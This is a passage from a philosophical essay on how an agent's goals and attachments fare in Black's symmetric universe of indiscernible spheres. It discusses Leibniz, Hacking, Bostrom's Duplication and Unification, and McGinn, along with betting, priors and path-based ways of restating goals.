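Someone who doesn't care which sphere is which might still want there to be more of them. Hacking used Leibniz's view that richness comes from variety to argue that a whole chessboard is no better than a quarter of one. But Leibniz also seems to give a reason to favour a second sphere, since he told Clarke that matter is more perfect than empty space and that God would have filled any gap that could be filled without making something else less perfect.

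Leibniz never had to choose between quantity and variety, because he thought they always went together. In his view, every piece of matter is endlessly divided and contains "a World of other Creatures", and no piece is perfectly like another, so adding matter always adds something new. In Black's universe, however, a second sphere adds matter without adding variety.

For some goods, variety seems to be what matters. A library with two copies of every book contains no more literature than a library with one of each. Pain is different, as we can see by supposing that exact twins on the two spheres both have toothache and a dentist can treat only one. If a second copy of a pain adds nothing, treating one twin hardly improves matters, because the same kind of pain continues on the other sphere. But it is hard to believe the treatment is pointless.

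Someone who values only variety also needs a rule for near copies. If any difference gives a life its full value, a detail as trivial as the number of horns on the dragon in Adams's dream could decide whether a twin's life counts. If the value depends on the size of the difference, the suffering of a person very like somebody else hardly matters. The second rule works well for books, since a new printing with one misprint corrected adds very little to a library, but neither rule is acceptable for people.

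One could instead deny that there are two toothaches. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification), and he argues for Duplication. One of his arguments concerns a universe so large that every possible human experience occurs somewhere. If Unification were true, nobody in that universe could add or prevent an experience, so it would be hard to see what good relieving anyone's pain would do.

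Bostrom's argument does not refute L. Unification merges experiences whenever the brains match, but L merges people only if everything around them, however distant, matches too. In a large universe without perfect symmetry, two people with identical brains would still have different relations to other things, so L would count two people and two pains. Bostrom starts with two brains and asks how many experiences they have, whereas K and L disagree about how many brains there are.

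Bostrom also argues that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. If a computer runs a mind on unreliable parts, or duplicates only some of the process, there may be a fraction of an extra experience. These fractions depend on physical facts about how the machine works. The closed line has no corresponding fact that would make the number of toothaches one and a half, so Bostrom's argument doesn't support that count, even for someone who accepts Hacking's view.

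### Keeping the goal and guessing the number

An agent whose goal was written for two spheres can keep it unchanged and treat the number of spheres as a fact that it doesn't know. In the earlier bet between an iron universe and a copper one, an agent that wants as many polished spheres as possible should then choose iron if it thinks K is more likely to be right than L. If q is the chance that an iron universe has two spheres, the comparison is:

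0.4 × (1 + q) > 0.6, which is true when q > ½

This approach copes well if the twins diverge, because the goal already covers cases in which their spheres differ.

The trouble comes before the spheres diverge, when no observation can improve the agent's guess about how many there are. The closed line might have one sphere, two, or any larger number. Suppose that one agent gives n spheres a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so it expects two spheres on average. A second agent makes the probability proportional to 1/n². It is about 61 per cent sure that there is only one sphere, compared with 50 per cent for the first agent, but its expected number of spheres is infinite, because large numbers don't become unlikely fast enough. If the second agent values each polished sphere equally, it should bet on the iron universe however small the chance that the universe is iron.

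An attachment has a similar drawback. The woman on the closed line might forbid her friend to go for a long walk because she fears a loss that neither of them would ever notice and that may not be possible.

### Restating the goal in qualities

The agent could drop both "this sphere" and the number of spheres from its goal, and want only that some sphere be polished, or that every sphere be polished. K and L would then agree about what to do as long as the spheres match, and the twins' goals would never conflict.

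The drawback is that everything becomes replaceable. Missy's owners had a goal of this kind, and so would a woman who didn't mind which of the two friends came back. This attitude is even harder to take toward oneself. In *The Value of a Life*, the philosopher Colin McGinn imagines a person with a million exact duplicates around the universe, any of whom could step in if that person died. Other people might not notice the difference. McGinn asks whether the person's value to themselves would also depend on being unique, and it seems clear that it would not.

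If the twins diverge, the choice between "some sphere" and "every sphere" begins to matter. An agent that chose "some sphere" should be content to let its own sphere rust as long as its twin's is polished.

### Following the path

Another option is to tie the goal to how the agent came to know the object. The goal would then be about the sphere the agent has been standing on since it began, or the friend the woman met as a child and has followed ever since. This is close to Grau's idea of a shared history. It also works under both descriptions, because K's line and L's line unroll into the same endless row of spheres. K and L can both understand "the sphere reached by staying here" and "the sphere reached by going two miles forward", though they disagree about whether these are the same sphere.

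If the twins diverge, the agent knows what to do without choosing a new goal, because it has never left its sphere. Its twin will put the other sphere first, so the two agents may compete for the same polish, but people with different friends and homes often have similar conflicts.

The path can also lead the agent on pointless journeys. If it walks two miles to a matching sphere, it has to walk back to be sure of polishing the right one, even though, according to L, it was already standing on the right one. The woman would have to follow her friend for two miles, and according to L she would be walking round the universe to reach someone who was standing next to her. An agent that forgot its route could not recover its goal.

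A path also preserves only what Cohen calls personal value. It gives the agent no reason to care about a sphere that nobody has visited, even though that sphere could be just as valuable in itself. This is a small loss for someone attached to a friend or a home, and following the path is probably their best course. But a path does not help an agent that wants as many polished spheres as possible, because that agent needs to know whether two paths lead to the same sphere.

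### Accepting that the goal was indeterminate

Finally, the agent can accept that its goal never settled these cases. It would still polish the sphere, since that is better whether there is one sphere or two. But if it wanted as many polished spheres as possible, it would have no preference between the iron bet, which is worth 0.4 or 0.8 depending on the count, and the copper bet, which is worth 0.6.

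This can leave the agent worse off. Suppose it holds a ticket for the iron bet and someone offers to swap it for a copper ticket. The agent has no preference, so it may agree. It may then swap the copper ticket for an iron ticket with a prize one tenth smaller, which is worth 0.36 or 0.72. It now holds a worse ticket than it started with. The agent can protect itself by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse, but what it should choose will then depend on its past offers as well as its current options.

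When the twins diverge, the agent has to decide what its goal will mean from then on, and its twin might decide differently.

A stranger problem is that, on Hacking's view, whether there are definitely two toothaches today depends on whether the twins ever come to differ, as with the duplicated stars. An agent that accepts this and wants to avoid definitely having caused two pains would have a reason to keep the twins exactly alike forever, even though this would not make anyone's tooth hurt less.
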